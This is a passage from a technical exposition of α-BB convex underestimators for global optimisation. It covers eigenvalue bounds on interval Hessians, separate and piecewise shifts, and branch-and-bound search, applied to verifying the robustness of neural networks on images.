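This bound is never looser than Gerschgorin's. Applying Gerschgorin's theorem to $L_H$ subtracts the radius and the absolute value of the midpoint of each off-diagonal interval, which add up to the larger of $|\underline h_{ij}|$ and $|\overline h_{ij}|$. The theorem therefore gives the same bound for $L_H$ as for the interval Hessian, and the smallest eigenvalue of $L_H$ can't be below it. For the matrix of ones with a zero diagonal, all the radii are zero, so $L_H$ equals the matrix and the bound is exact, at $-1$. In the two-variable example, where the intervals are wide and those off the diagonal are nearly centred on zero, α falls only from 21.93 to 21.89. Abad Rocamora and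 colleagues chose the lower bounding Hessian for polynomial networks.

Another approach uses the characteristic polynomial, $\det(\lambda I - H)$, whose roots are the eigenvalues of $H$. When the entries of $H$ are intervals, so are the coefficients of the polynomial. Kharitonov's theorem reduces questions about all the polynomials in such a family to questions about a few extreme ones. For a lower bound on the eigenvalues, one is enough. At a negative $\lambda$, even powers are positive and odd powers are negative, so the lowest polynomial in the family has the lower ends of the even-power coefficients and the upper ends of the odd-power coefficients. If $n$ is even, this polynomial is positive to the left of all its roots, so the others are also positive there and have no roots. (For odd $n$, the signs are reversed.) In the example, the trace of the matrix is at least $-41.68$ and its determinant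 is at least $-43.37$, so the extreme polynomial is $\lambda^2 + 41.68\lambda - 43.37$. Its smallest root is $-42.70$, which gives $\alpha = 21.35$.

Finding the coefficients takes the most computation. Written out in full, an $n \times n$ determinant has $n!$ terms. Shorter formulas reuse intermediate results, but in interval arithmetic this reuse tends to widen the coefficients.

Hertz's method finds the smallest eigenvalue of the interval matrix exactly. It uses the fact that the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ is the minimum, over unit vectors $v$, of

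$$v^{\top} H v = \sum_i h_{ii}v_i^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} h_{ij}v_iv_j .$$

For a fixed $v$, the lowest value comes from taking $\underline h_{ij}$ where $v_iv_j$ is positive and $\overline h_{ij}$ where it is negative. On the diagonal it always comes from the lower end. The choice depends only on the signs of the components of $v$, and there are $2^n$ sign patterns. Reversing every sign leaves the products unchanged, so $2^{n-1}$ matrices are enough. The smallest of all their eigenvalues is the answer. In the example there are two matrices, and the worse one is

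$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.84 & -3.00 \\ -3.00 & -40.84 \end{pmatrix},$$

with smallest eigenvalue $-41.07$ and $\alpha = 20.54$. With ten variables the method needs 512 matrices, and for an image with 784 pixels it would need $2^{783}$.

The table lists the results for the example. The values of α are rounded up so that they still guarantee convexity, and the gaps are computed from the unrounded values. The iteration counts are for α-BB and come from the 1998 paper. The rows for interval methods without a count follow from the formulas above.

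| Method | Cost for $n$ variables | α | Maximum gap | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerschgorin | $n^2$ | 21.93 | 71.24 | 19 |
| E-matrix, $E=0$ | $n^3$ | 20.54 | 66.75 | – |
| Mori and Kokame | $n^3$ | 65.57 | 213.09 | 31 |
| Lower bounding Hessian | $n^3$ | 21.89 | 71.11 | – |
| Kharitonov | up to $n!$ terms | 21.35 | 69.39 | – |
| Hertz | $2^{n-1}n^3$ | 20.54 | 66.73 | 18 |
| Exact eigenvalue | non-convex problem | 1.1967 | 3.89 | – |

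### Where the loss comes from

Apart from Mori and Kokame's, the methods give values of α that differ by less than 7%. Hertz's method finds the interval matrix's smallest eigenvalue exactly, but its α is still 17 times the exact α computed from the true Hessians. About 93% of the gap between Gerschgorin's α and the exact one comes from replacing the true Hessians with an interval matrix, and only 7% comes from the cruder eigenvalue bound. For this function, using Hertz's exponential-time method instead of Gerschgorin's would save one iteration out of 19.

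Most of the trouble is in a single entry. The second derivative of $-x/(y^2+1)$ with respect to $y$ appeared above as

$$\frac{2x(y^2+1)^2 - 8xy^2(y^2+1)}{(y^2+1)^4},$$

and interval arithmetic puts it between $-40$ and 32. To reach $-40$, the first term of the numerator must have $x=-1$ and the second must have $x = 2$, while the denominator must have $y = 0$ even though both terms of the numerator have $y^2=1$. The same derivative can be written as

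$$\frac{2x}{(y^2+1)^2}\left(1 - \frac{4y^2}{y^2+1}\right).$$

Now $x$ occurs once, and the interval shrinks to $[-12, 6]$. With this entry, Hertz's exact method gives $\alpha = 6.78$ instead of 20.54. Gerschgorin's method, which takes the least computation, gives 7.93, still far better than the 20.54 that Hertz's method gives with the worse formula.

The true range of this derivative is only $[-2, 4]$, and using it would lower Hertz's α to 2.51. The remaining excess over 1.1967 comes from the other terms and from combinations of Hessian entries that do not occur at any point in the box.

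The effect can be much larger. In the pseudoethane problem, which asks for the lowest-energy shape of a small molecule, the 1998 paper reports an initial α of 37,378.9. A better interval calculation reduced it by a factor of 60, to 620.8, but this is still more than 90 times the 6.7 given by the exact eigenvalues.

More precise eigenvalue bounds for interval matrices cannot close such a gap. *An interval-matrix branch-and-bound algorithm for bounding eigenvalues* presents a method that splits the intervals of the matrix entries and bounds the eigenvalues of each part with Rohn's method, which is the E-matrix bound with $E=0$. Assuming exact arithmetic, it reaches any chosen precision in finite time. But it converges to the value that Hertz's method computes, so the error in the interval Hessian itself remains.

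Splitting the original box reduces that error, because the intervals of the Hessian's entries narrow as the box shrinks. This may be why a threefold difference in α in the example led to only 31 iterations instead of 19. However, Schulze Darup and colleagues point out that Gerschgorin's bound does not in general approach the true eigenvalue even when the box shrinks to a point, since the theorem is inexact for ordinary matrices too. Hertz's bound does approach it, and so does the bound from the lower bounding Hessian, because the interval radii go to zero and $L_H$ becomes the Hessian at that point.

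### Bounding eigenvalues without an interval Hessian

In papers from 2008 and 2011, Mönnigmann developed a different approach, which Schulze Darup and colleagues call eigenvalue arithmetic. The program again breaks the function into elementary operations. For each intermediate result, it keeps an interval for the value, an interval for each component of the gradient, and one interval that contains all the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which it never forms.

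The rules come from the chain rule. The Hessian of a sum $g + h$ is the sum of the two Hessians, and the smallest eigenvalue of a sum of matrices is at least the sum of their smallest eigenvalues, so the program adds the intervals. For an exponential,

$$\nabla^2 e^g = e^g\big(\nabla^2 g + \nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}\big).$$

With two or more variables, the matrix $\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}$ has the eigenvalues 0 and $|\nabla g|^2$, which the program can bound from the gradient. For a product,

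$$\nabla^2 (gh) = h\,\nabla^2 g + g\,\nabla^2 h + \nabla g\,\nabla h^{\top} + \nabla h\,\nabla g^{\top}.$$

The sum of the last two terms has eigenvalues $\nabla g \cdot \nabla h \pm |\nabla g||\nabla h|$, which also depend only on the gradients. Any other eigenvalues are zero.

Schulze Darup and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with

$$\varphi(x_1,x_2,x_3) = \exp\big(x_1 - 2x_2^2 + 3x_3^3\big)$$

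for $x_1$ between $-0.3$ and 0.2, $x_2$ between $-0.1$ and 0.6, and $x_3$ between $-0.4$ and 0.5. The term $x_1$ is linear and contributes only zero eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of the Hessian of $-2x_2^2$ are at least $-4$, and those of $3x_3^3$ are at least $18 \times (-0.4) = -7.2$. Adding them gives $-11.2$ for the exponent. The exponential is at most $e^{0.575} = 1.777$, and the outer product of the gradient has no negative eigenvalues, so the final bound is $-11.2 \times 1.777 = -19.904$.

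On the interval Hessian of the same function, Gerschgorin's method gives $-26.391$ and Hertz's method, which is exact for interval matrices, gives $-20.597$. The eigenvalue arithmetic gives a tighter bound than either because it bounds the eigenvalues of the function's own Hessians, while the interval Hessian also contains other matrices. It takes 207 elementary operations here, compared with 596 for the interval Hessian and Gerschgorin's bound. All three bounds are well below the true smallest eigenvalue, which is $-4e^{0.575}$, about $-7.11$, at the point $(0.2, 0, 0.5)$.

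Schulze Darup and colleagues compared the arithmetic with Gerschgorin's and Hertz's methods on 1,522 functions of two to ten variables from a collection of optimisation benchmarks, using 100 random boxes for each function. For the lower eigenvalue bound, which determines α, the arithmetic was tighter than Gerschgorin's method in 15% of cases, equally tight in 61% and looser in 24%. It was tighter than Hertz's method in only 2.5%. Its main advantage was speed. On average it took 39% of the operations that Gerschgorin's method needed with forward differentiation, and about 14% for functions of ten variables. These two methods share most of their intermediate results, so a program can run both with little extra computation and keep the better bound.

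*Improved automatic computation of Hessian matrix spectral bounds* (Schulze Darup and Mönnigmann, 2016) traces a systematic weakness of the arithmetic to zero eigenvalues. An intermediate result often depends on only one or two of the variables, and its Hessian has a zero eigenvalue for each missing variable. For example, the Hessian of $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ has the eigenvalue 2 twice, but the Hessian of each square has the eigenvalues 0 and 2, so the arithmetic adds $[0,2]$ and $[0,2]$ to get $[0,4]$. The improved version records which variables enter each intermediate result non-linearly and leaves out the superfluous zeros. When two terms have no such variable in common, the Hessian of their sum splits into separate blocks, and its smallest eigenvalue is the smaller of the two blocks' smallest eigenvalues rather than their sum.

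This correction also helps with the exponential. The terms $-2x_2^2$ and $3x_3^3$ share no variable, so the bound for the exponent is $-7.2$ instead of $-11.2$, and the final bound rises from $-19.90$ to $-12.80$. The corresponding α falls from 9.96 to 6.40, compared with an exact value of 3.56.

For some convex functions, the correction removes the need for a shift. Schulze Darup and Mönnigmann state that the original arithmetic can never prove that a function of several variables is convex if its calculation involves a product of two intermediate results. For $x_1^2 + x_2e^{x_2}$ on the unit square, the original gives a lower bound of $-1.72$ on the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue, and so an α of 0.86. The improved version gives a bound of exactly 2, which shows that the function is convex and that α can be zero. The improved version's bounds are never looser than the original's, and both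 versions need on the order of $n$ times as many operations as one evaluation of the function. For each function, the program has to identify which variables matter only once, however many boxes it examines.

On the same 1,522 functions, the improved version matched or beat Hertz's method in 82.2% of cases, counting lower and upper eigenvalue bounds together, while the original did so in 20.8%. These totals overstate the typical gain because 1,078 of the functions have three variables, and on these the improved version succeeded in 98% of cases. Schulze Darup and colleagues attribute the large number of three-variable functions to a single benchmark problem. On all the other functions, the improved version succeeded in about 44% of cases, compared with 26% for the original. Its success rate on these varied widely with dimension, from 2% for the 15 functions of eight variables to 54% for the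 62 functions of two variables. Schulze Darup and Mönnigmann see no trend with dimension and consider the method attractive for large problems because it needs little computation, but their tests stop at ten variables.

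## Choosing a separate shift for each variable, and later refinements

A uniform shift adds the same upward curvature to every variable, enough to offset the strongest downward curvature in any direction anywhere in the box. This makes the gap larger than necessary when the function curves downwards in only a few variables. Take $f(x) = -x_1^2$ as a function of 784 pixels, each free to move by $\epsilon$ either way. The smallest eigenvalue of its Hessian is $-2$, so a uniform shift needs $\alpha = 1$ and has a maximum gap of $784\epsilon^2$. Only the first pixel needs a shift, so setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and the other shifts to zero reduces the maximum gap to $\epsilon^2$.

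The reduction is this large because the function's downward direction lies along an axis. The function $-(x_1 + \dots + x_n)^2/n$ also curves downwards in only one direction and has the same smallest eigenvalue, but that direction involves every variable equally, so separate shifts cannot make the gap smaller than the $n\epsilon^2$ given by a uniform shift.

The two-variable example from 1998 is closer to the first case. In its interval Hessian, the second derivative can fall to $-40.84$ in $y$ but only to $-0.84$ in $x$. Gerschgorin's uniform shift of 21.93 comes from $y$, but $x$ has the wider range and accounts for 49.32 of the maximum gap of 71.24.

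### The scaled Gerschgorin formula

Gerschgorin's theorem gives one bound per row of the Hessian, and the uniform method keeps only the worst. The scaled version turns each row's bound into a shift for that row's variable. Choose a positive number $d_i$ for each variable, write $|h_{ij}|$ for the larger of $|\underline h_{ij}|$ and $|\overline h_{ij}|$, and set

$$\alpha_i = \max\left\{0,\; -\tfrac12\Big(\underline h_{ii} - \sum_{j\ne i} |h_{ij}|\,\frac{d_j}{d_i}\Big)\right\}.$$

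Gerschgorin's theorem shows that these shifts are large enough. For any matrix $H$ in the interval Hessian, we add $2\alpha_i$ to each diagonal entry, then multiply each column $j$ by $d_j$ and divide each row $i$ by $d_i$. The rescaling doesn't change the eigenvalues. The diagonal entry of row $i$ is now at least $\underline h_{ii} + 2\alpha_i$, and the absolute values of the other entries in the row sum to at most $\sum_{j \ne i} |h_{ij}|d_j/d_i$. The choice of $\alpha_i$ makes the first bound at least as large as the second, so the shifted matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

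The simplest scaling is $d_i = 1$ for every variable. In the example, this gives shifts of 1.93 for $x$ and 21.93 for $y$, and the maximum gap falls from 71.24 to 26.24. The usual recommendation is $d_i = u_i - l_i$, the width of the variable's range. A larger $d_i$ reduces a variable's own shift and increases the others'. This helps when the variable is wide, because the gap depends on the square of its width. In the example, scaling by width lowers the shift for $x$ to 1.43, raises the shift for $y$ to 22.68, and reduces the gap slightly further, to 25.87. The 1998 paper reports that the scaled method reduced iterations from 19 to 13.

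No other separate shifts based on the same interval Hessian can beat 25.87. Let $w$ be the vector of widths, and let $M$ be the matrix with the lower ends $\underline h_{ii}$ on its diagonal and $-|h_{ij}|$ elsewhere. If the shifts leave $M$ without negative eigenvalues, then $w^\top(M + 2\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha))w \ge 0$, which rearranges to

$$\tfrac14\sum_i \alpha_i w_i^2 \;\ge\; -\tfrac18\, w^\top M w .$$

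The left-hand side is the maximum gap. Range scaling makes the inequality an equality, provided the formula does not cut off any shift at zero. In the example, $M$ belongs to the interval Hessian, so every valid choice of shifts must satisfy the inequality, and only tighter intervals can reduce the gap further. With the rewritten formula for the second derivative in $y$, range scaling gives a gap of 11.87.

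A bad scaling can remove the entire benefit. If $d$ is the eigenvector of $M$ for its smallest eigenvalue, every row gives the same shift. In the example, that shift is 20.54 and the gap returns to 66.73.

For image verification, the two standard scalings often coincide because every pixel has a range of width $2\epsilon$ unless it starts within $\epsilon$ of black or white. The limits on brightness shorten the range of those pixels, so a fully black pixel has a range of width $\epsilon$.

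### H-matrices and the semidefinite programme

The 1998 paper describes two more methods for separate shifts. The H-matrix method uses a test for positive definiteness, the property of having only positive eigenvalues. An interval matrix is an H-matrix if some positive vector $d$ satisfies

$$\langle h_{ii}\rangle\, d_i \;>\; \sum_{j\ne i}|h_{ij}|\,d_j \qquad\text{for every } i,$$

where $\langle h_{ii}\rangle$ is the smallest absolute value in the diagonal interval. By Gerschgorin's argument, no matrix in the interval can then have a zero eigenvalue. Eigenvalues vary continuously with the entries, so none of them can change sign anywhere in the interval. If the midpoint matrix is positive definite, all the other matrices are too. The method looks for shifts that make the shifted interval Hessian pass both tests.

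A program can find $d$, if it exists, by solving one linear system with $\langle h_{ii}\rangle$ on the diagonal, $-|h_{ij}|$ off the diagonal and 1 in every entry of the right-hand side. Solving it takes on the order of $n^3$ operations. The matrix is an H-matrix exactly when every component of the solution is positive. When the diagonal intervals are positive, the H-matrix condition holds only if some scaling makes all the scaled Gerschgorin shifts zero. The test therefore determines whether any scaling would prove convexity.

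The other method minimises the maximum gap directly, with the lower bounding Hessian $L_H$ in place of the true Hessians:

$$\min_{\alpha \ge 0}\; \tfrac14\sum_i \alpha_i (u_i - l_i)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_H + 2\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha)\ \text{having no negative eigenvalue.}$$

This is a semidefinite programme, a convex problem that standard solvers can solve to global optimality. In the example, it gives a gap of 26.23, and α-BB needs 14 iterations, one more than with the scaled Gerschgorin shifts.

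| Shifts | α for $x$ | α for $y$ | Maximum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Gerschgorin | 21.93 | 21.93 | 71.24 |
| Scaled Gerschgorin, $d_i = 1$ | 1.93 | 21.93 | 26.24 |
| Scaled Gerschgorin, $d_i = u_i - l_i$ | 1.43 | 22.68 | 25.87 |
| Semidefinite programme | 1.91 | 21.95 | 26.23 |

The programme finds the best shifts for $L_H$, but $L_H$ is already a pessimistic bound. Its construction subtracts the radius of the off-diagonal interval, 2.92, from both diagonal entries, which is equivalent to scaling with $d_i = 1$. This leaves the programme only the off-diagonal midpoint, $-0.08$, to work with. Weighting the radii by $d_j/d_i$ with range scaling still gives a valid lower bound, and the programme then also reaches 25.87.

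The iteration counts also show that the maximum gap is an imperfect predictor of the length of the search, which depends on the bounds in all later boxes. The gap is only the distance between the function and its underestimator at the centre of one box.

With many variables and narrow intervals, the semidefinite programme has an advantage because $L_H$ preserves the signs of the off-diagonal entries. For the earlier Hessian with zeros on the diagonal and ones everywhere else, and 784 variables with intervals of equal width, the scaled Gerschgorin formula gives every variable a shift of 391.5. The semidefinite programme gives 0.5, which is exact. A uniform shift based on $L_H$ is also exact in this case, so separate shifts are not always better than a uniform one.

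### Correcting the scaled shifts

Range scaling loses its guarantee when the formula cuts off some shift at zero. The diagonal entry in that row is then larger than convexity requires, and the surplus goes unused. Hladík (2018), in *On the Efficient Gerschgorin Inclusion Usage in the Global Optimization αBB Method*, gives a cheap correction. For such a row, reduce $d_i$ until the surplus disappears:

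$$d_i = \frac{1}{\underline h_{ii}}\sum_{j\ne i}|h_{ij}|\,d_j .$$

The shift for variable $i$ stays at zero, and the shifts of the variables coupled to it can only fall.

His example is $5x_1x_2^2 + \tfrac{100}{3}x_1^3 - \tfrac76 x_2^3$ with both variables between 1 and 2. The interval Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix}[200,400] & [10,20]\\ [10,20] & [-4,13]\end{pmatrix}.$$

With equal scaling, the first shift is zero and the second is $\tfrac12(4+20) = 12$. The first row has a surplus of 180, so $d_1$ can fall from 1 to $20/200 = 0.1$. The second shift then becomes $\tfrac12(4 + 20\times 0.1) = 3$, and the maximum gap falls from 3 to 0.75. A uniform shift based on the exact smallest eigenvalue gives a maximum gap of about 1.49, so in this case the separate shifts with equal scaling were worse than the best uniform shift.

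Correcting one row at a time may never finish, because each correction can create a surplus elsewhere. Hladík therefore also gives a version that solves a linear system to correct all rows with a surplus at once, and proves that it ends after at most $n-1$ rounds. In his tests on random matrices with 3 to 20 variables, it took slightly more than one round on average and never more than three. He conjectures that this version always finds the best scaling, and his experiments produced no counterexample.

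Another way to recover the surplus is to trim the shifts after computing them. Suppose a symmetric matrix has a positive definite block $A$, a last column $b$ and a last diagonal entry $c$. By Haynsworth's theorem on the signs of eigenvalues, the whole matrix has no negative eigenvalue exactly when

$$r = c - b^\top A^{-1}b \;\ge\; 0 .$$

Any positive $r$ is an excess that a program can remove from the last diagonal entry. In Hladík's example, the shift of 12 raises the lowest value of the second diagonal entry from $-4$ to 20. The excess is at least $20 - 20^2/200 = 18$, and since each unit of α adds 2 to the diagonal, the shift can fall by 9, again to 3. With more variables, the program repeats the calculation with each variable in last place and normally removes only part of the excess each time, so that later variables' shifts can fall too. On random interval matrices, this trimming reduced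 the maximum gap of the scaled Gerschgorin shifts by 7.4% on average with three variables and by 16.3% with seven. Trimming takes far more computation than the original formula, and these percentages do not show whether it shortens the search overall.

### Changing the added function

Even with ideal shifts, a parabola adds the same curvature across the whole range of a variable. Akrotirianakis and Floudas replaced it with a product of exponentials:

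$$L(x) = f(x) - \sum_{i=1}^n \big(1 - e^{\gamma_i(u_i - x_i)}\big)\big(1 - e^{\gamma_i(x_i - l_i)}\big), \qquad \gamma_i \ge 0 .$$

Both factors are zero or negative inside the box, so the term lowers the function, and it vanishes at the corners. For small $\gamma_i$ it is nearly the α-BB term with $\alpha_i = \gamma_i^2$. The curvature it adds, $\gamma_i^2\big(e^{\gamma_i(u_i-x_i)} + e^{\gamma_i(x_i-l_i)}\big)$, is lowest in the middle of the range and grows towards the ends.

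The exponential term suits functions that curve downwards most strongly near the edges of the box. For $-x^4$ on $[-1,1]$, whose true minimum is $-1$, α-BB needs $\alpha = 6$ and gives a lower bound of $-6$. The exponential term achieves convexity with $\gamma = 1.1$ and gives a bound of about $-4.02$. For the W-shaped quartic $x^4 - 2x^2$ on $[-2,2]$, which curves downwards in the middle, the exponential bound is about $-9.40$, looser than α-BB's $-8$. Floudas, Akrotirianakis and colleagues (2005), in *Global optimization in the 21st century*, report a proof that the exponential form improves on α-BB, but the W-shaped quartic shows that this cannot hold for every function when α is exact. Akrotirianakis and Floudas (2004), in *Computational experience with a new class of convex underestimators*, built the exponential form into a branch-and-bound algorithm for problems whose only constraints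 are the sides of a box, as in robustness verification.

Meyer and Floudas, in *Convex Underestimation of C2 Continuous Functions by Piecewise Quadratic Perturbation*, kept the parabola but let its curvature vary. They cut the range of each variable into pieces and use a different α on each. On piece $k$ of variable $i$, which runs from $x_i^{k-1}$ to $x_i^k$, the amount subtracted from $f$ is

$$q_i^k(x_i) = \alpha_i^k\,(x_i - x_i^{k-1})(x_i^k - x_i) + \beta_i^k x_i + \gamma_i^k .$$

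The linear coefficients $\beta_i^k$ and constants $\gamma_i^k$ make the pieces join without a jump or a kink and make the total zero at both ends of the range. Their values come from a system of linear equations with an explicit solution.

The W-shaped quartic is convex beyond $\pm 0.6$, so cutting $[-2,2]$ at those two points leaves $\alpha = 2$ on the middle piece and $\alpha = 0$ on the outer ones. The subtracted function is $4.08 - 2x^2$ on the middle piece and falls linearly to zero on the outer pieces. The underestimator is therefore $x^4 - 4.08$ in the middle, and the lower bound improves from $-8$ to $-4.08$ without splitting the problem itself. Meyer and Floudas also allow $\alpha$ to be negative where $f$ is strictly convex, subject to conditions that keep the underestimator below $f$. Setting $\alpha = -0.16$ on the outer pieces raises the bound slightly, to about $-3.77$.

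Meyer and Floudas tested the piecewise method on a problem with three variables and the objective $s(x_1)s(x_2) + s(x_2)s(x_3)$, where $s$ is the Shubert function, a sum of five cosines with many local minima. When the program treated each product as a general function of two variables, the piecewise method cut the iterations from 250,952 to 73,427 and the computing time by a factor of about five. In another formulation, McCormick's planes bounded the products and the piecewise method bounded only $s$. The iterations then fell from 51,150 to 998, and the computing time fell by a factor of 37. Meyer and Floudas attribute the difference mainly to the better quality of their underestimator for functions of one variable.

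Most of the extra work goes into bounding the Hessian on each piece. For an image with 784 pixels, cutting each pixel's range into three pieces would mean bounding second derivatives on 2,352 slabs of the box. One proposal is to store the interval Hessians that the search computes at each node and reuse them at other nodes.

### Quadratics with cross terms

The classical term changes only the diagonal of the Hessian, so it has to overpower the off-diagonal entries from there. Akrotirianakis, Meyer and Floudas in 2004, and Skjäl, Westerlund, Misener and Floudas in 2012, developed a form that can change every entry. In Hladík's notation it is

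$$L(x) = f(x) - (u - x)^\top P\,(x - l) + q ,$$

where $P$ is a symmetric matrix with a non-negative diagonal. The Hessian of $L$ is $\nabla^2 f + 2P$. If $P$ has non-zero entries off the diagonal, the quadratic term may raise the function in part of the box, and the correction $q$ is there to bring $L$ back below $f$.

The function $xy + yz + zx$ on the cube from $-1$ to 1 shows what this can gain. Its minimum is $-1$, and the smallest eigenvalue of its Hessian is also $-1$. Since the three variables are interchangeable, the best diagonal shift is the uniform $\alpha = \tfrac12$, and

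$$L = \tfrac12(x+y+z)^2 - \tfrac32 .$$

Now put $\tfrac13$ on the diagonal of $P$, $-\tfrac16$ elsewhere, and set $q = -\tfrac43$. The result is

$$L = \tfrac13(x+y+z)^2 - \tfrac43 .$$

This function is also convex. It lies below $f$ because the difference between them is $\tfrac43 - \tfrac16\big[(x-y)^2 + (y-z)^2 + (z-x)^2\big]$, and the bracket never exceeds 8 in the cube. The lower bound rises from $-1.5$ to $-1.33$, and the maximum gap shrinks from 1.5 to 1.33.

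No convex underestimator of this function can have a maximum gap below 1. The function is $-1$ at the opposite corners $(1,1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1,1)$, so a convex function below it is at most $-1$ at their midpoint, the centre of the box, where $f = 0$. For a quadratic function of two variables, the same argument shows that the best diagonal shifts achieve the smallest possible maximum gap. Cross terms can therefore reduce the maximum gap of a quadratic only if it has at least three variables. Choosing $P$ and $q$ is harder when the Hessian varies, because $P$ has about $n^2/2$ entries and $q$ must keep the bound valid over the entire box.

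### Which choice suits which problem

A method that gives a smaller gap on a single box can still be slower overall, because a tighter bound can take more time to compute than it saves by reducing splitting. In *Computational Comparison of Convex Underestimators*, Guzman, Hasan and Floudas (2014) compared the alternatives for use in branch and bound. *Performance of convex underestimators in a branch-and-bound framework* makes the same comparison.

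For problems with a few variables and a Hessian that is quick to compute, the piecewise method is the natural first refinement, especially if the function splits into terms that each depend on one variable. The semidefinite programme and cross terms are also practical at this size. If the bound remains loose, better formulas for the second derivatives may help more than either.

Even with hundreds of variables, the scaled Gerschgorin formula and Hladík's correction for cases where some shifts are zero take little extra time once the interval Hessian is available. A verifier should still compare the resulting maximum gap with the maximum gap from a uniform shift based on the lower bounding Hessian, because the latter can be much smaller. It must then use one complete set of shifts, since taking the smaller shift for each variable can destroy convexity. In Hladík's example, the uncorrected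 separate shifts of 0 and 12 are valid, and so is the exact uniform shift of about 2.97, but shifts of 0 and 2.97 are not.

If the Hessian is too costly to compute entry by entry, as it may be for a large network, a single eigenvalue bound can still give separate shifts. Rescale each variable by the width of its range, $x_i = w_i t_i$, and let $\mu$ be a lower bound on the eigenvalues of the Hessian with respect to $t$. If $\mu$ is negative, the shifts

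$$\alpha_i = -\frac{\mu}{2w_i^2}$$

make the underestimator convex and give a maximum gap of $-n\mu/8$. In the 1998 example, this reduces the gap from 66.73 to 41.35 when the eigenvalue bound is Hertz's. If all the ranges have the same width, the shifts are all equal and the rescaling gains nothing.

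## Closing the gap by splitting the box

The α-BB lower bound of $-8$ on the W-shaped quartic $x^4 - 2x^2$ is far below the true minimum of $-1$. Branch and bound raises the bound by splitting the interval into parts and bounding the function on each part separately.

### The search, step by step

To find the minimum of $f$ over a box to within a tolerance $\tau$, the program proceeds as follows.

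1. Run a local search on $f$ over the whole box and record the lowest value found. This is the upper bound. Minimise the convex underestimator to get a lower bound, and put the box on a list.
2. Take the part with the lowest lower bound off the list.
3. Split it in two, usually at the midpoint of one variable's range.
4. Run a local search on $f$ in each half, and update the upper bound if a lower value turns up.
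5. Build a new underestimator for each half from that half's own limits, and minimise it to get a lower bound.
6. Discard a half if its lower bound plus $\tau$ is at least the upper bound. Otherwise put it on the list.
7. Stop if the list is empty, or if every part on it now meets the test in step 6. Otherwise return to step 2.

At the end, no part can contain a value more than $\tau$ below the upper bound.

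Kumar and Bajaj use essentially this loop and always cut the longest side. Birgin, Floudas and Martínez (2007), in *Global minimization using an Augmented Lagrangian method with variable lower-level constraints*, take the parts in the order they joined the list, which spreads the local searches more widely. Their program tries a quick interval bound before it builds an underestimator, and it starts each local search from the underestimator's minimiser. It can also stop a convex minimisation early once the value is too low for the part to be discarded, because it will have to split that part anyway, but discarding a part requires a guaranteed lower bound.

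A verifier compares each lower bound with zero instead of with the best value found so far. It can stop as soon as every remaining part has a positive lower bound or it finds one point with a negative margin. If the network is robust, the verifier has to bound every part, so their order doesn't change the total work. The order affects only how soon the verifier finds a counterexample, if there is one.

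### Recomputing α or keeping it

On the half $[0,2]$, the second derivative of the quartic is still as low as $-4$, so α is still 2. The underestimator is

$$L(x) = x^4 - 2x^2 + 2x(x-2) = x^4 - 4x ,$$

with a minimum of $-3$ at $x=1$. One cut has raised the bound from $-8$ to $-3$, and by symmetry the same holds on $[-2,0]$. On $[0,1]$ the underestimator is $x^4 - 2x$ and the bound is $-1.19$.

On $[1,2]$ the second derivative is at least 8. Recomputing α there gives 0, so the underestimator is the quartic itself and the bound is exactly $-1$. Keeping $\alpha = 2$ instead gives the underestimator $x^4 - 6x + 4$ and a bound of $-1.15$.

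| Part | Recomputed α | Bound with recomputed α | Bound with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $[-2,2]$ | 2 | $-8$ | $-8$ |
| $[0,2]$ | 2 | $-3$ | $-3$ |
| $[0,1]$ | 2 | $-1.19$ | $-1.19$ |
| $[1,2]$ | 0 | $-1$ | $-1.15$ |
| $[0.5,1]$ | 0.5 | $-1.004$ | $-1.044$ |
| $[0.75,1]$ | 0 | $-1$ | $-1.011$ |

The original α is still large enough for every part of the box, because the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian over a part cannot be lower than its smallest eigenvalue over the whole box. The same is true of a complete set of separate shifts. The limits $l_i$ and $u_i$ in the quadratic term must change to those of the part, because otherwise the gap does not close at the part's corners.

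*The cluster problem revisited* (Wechsung, Schaber and Barton, 2013) notes that a recomputed α never grows as the boxes shrink. Range-scaled Gerschgorin shifts are an exception, because halving a variable's range doubles the weight of the off-diagonal entries in the formula for that variable's shift. The shift can therefore rise if the Hessian intervals hardly narrow. A program can then keep the parent box's shifts if they give the smaller gap.

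To find the quartic's minimum to within 0.01, the search bounds 11 intervals if it recomputes α each time and 31 if it keeps $\alpha = 2$. Recomputing avoids 20 intervals but requires ten extra Hessian bounds, so it saves time if bounding the Hessian takes less than twice as long as the rest of the work on an interval. A verifier may gain nothing from recomputing. If the margin were $x^4 - 2x^2 + 2$, both versions would need seven intervals to certify it, because all four quarters have positive bounds with either choice of α.

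Abad Rocamora and colleagues compute α only once per verification problem. For an image, the Hessian has hundreds of thousands of entries, and halving the range of one pixel usually leaves most of them nearly unchanged. For a polynomial network of degree two, the Hessian is constant, so recomputing α would give the same result every time.

A part can also shrink without being split. Birgin and colleagues use linear constraints to cut away regions that cannot contain the minimum. In verification, tangents to the underestimator can supply these constraints. Because the underestimator is convex, its tangents lie below it, so a counterexample can exist only where every tangent is zero or less. For the margin $x^4 - 2x^2 + 2$ on $[0,2]$, the tangents at the two ends restrict a counterexample to the interval from 0.5 to about 1.64. With α recomputed there as 0.5, the maximum gap is 0.16. The true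 minimum is 1, so the new bound is at least 0.84 and the verifier can certify $[0,2]$ without splitting it. This method is weaker with hundreds of variables, because a value of one pixel can be ruled out only if the constraints exclude it for every combination of the other pixels' values.

### How fast the bound converges

The maximum gap depends on the squares of the side lengths, so with α fixed, halving every side divides it by four. For example, the quartic has a minimum at $x=1$, and with $\alpha=2$ the lower bounds on $[0,1]$, $[0.5,1]$ and $[0.75,1]$ are below that minimum by 0.19, 0.044 and 0.011.

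Optimisation researchers describe this with the convergence order, which is the largest $\beta$ for which

$$\min f - \min L \;\le\; K w^{\beta}$$

holds on every sub-box, where $w$ is the length of its longest side and $K$ is a constant. Wechsung and colleagues show that α-BB has order two with $K \le \tfrac14 \alpha n$ for $n$ variables, where α is the largest shift on the original box. According to *Convex Relaxations for Global Optimization Under Uncertainty Described by Continuous Random Variables* (2017), a search of this kind needs at least order one to finish in a finite number of steps.

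For α-BB, finite termination follows directly from the gap. Suppose a part's longest side is at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{n\alpha}} .$$

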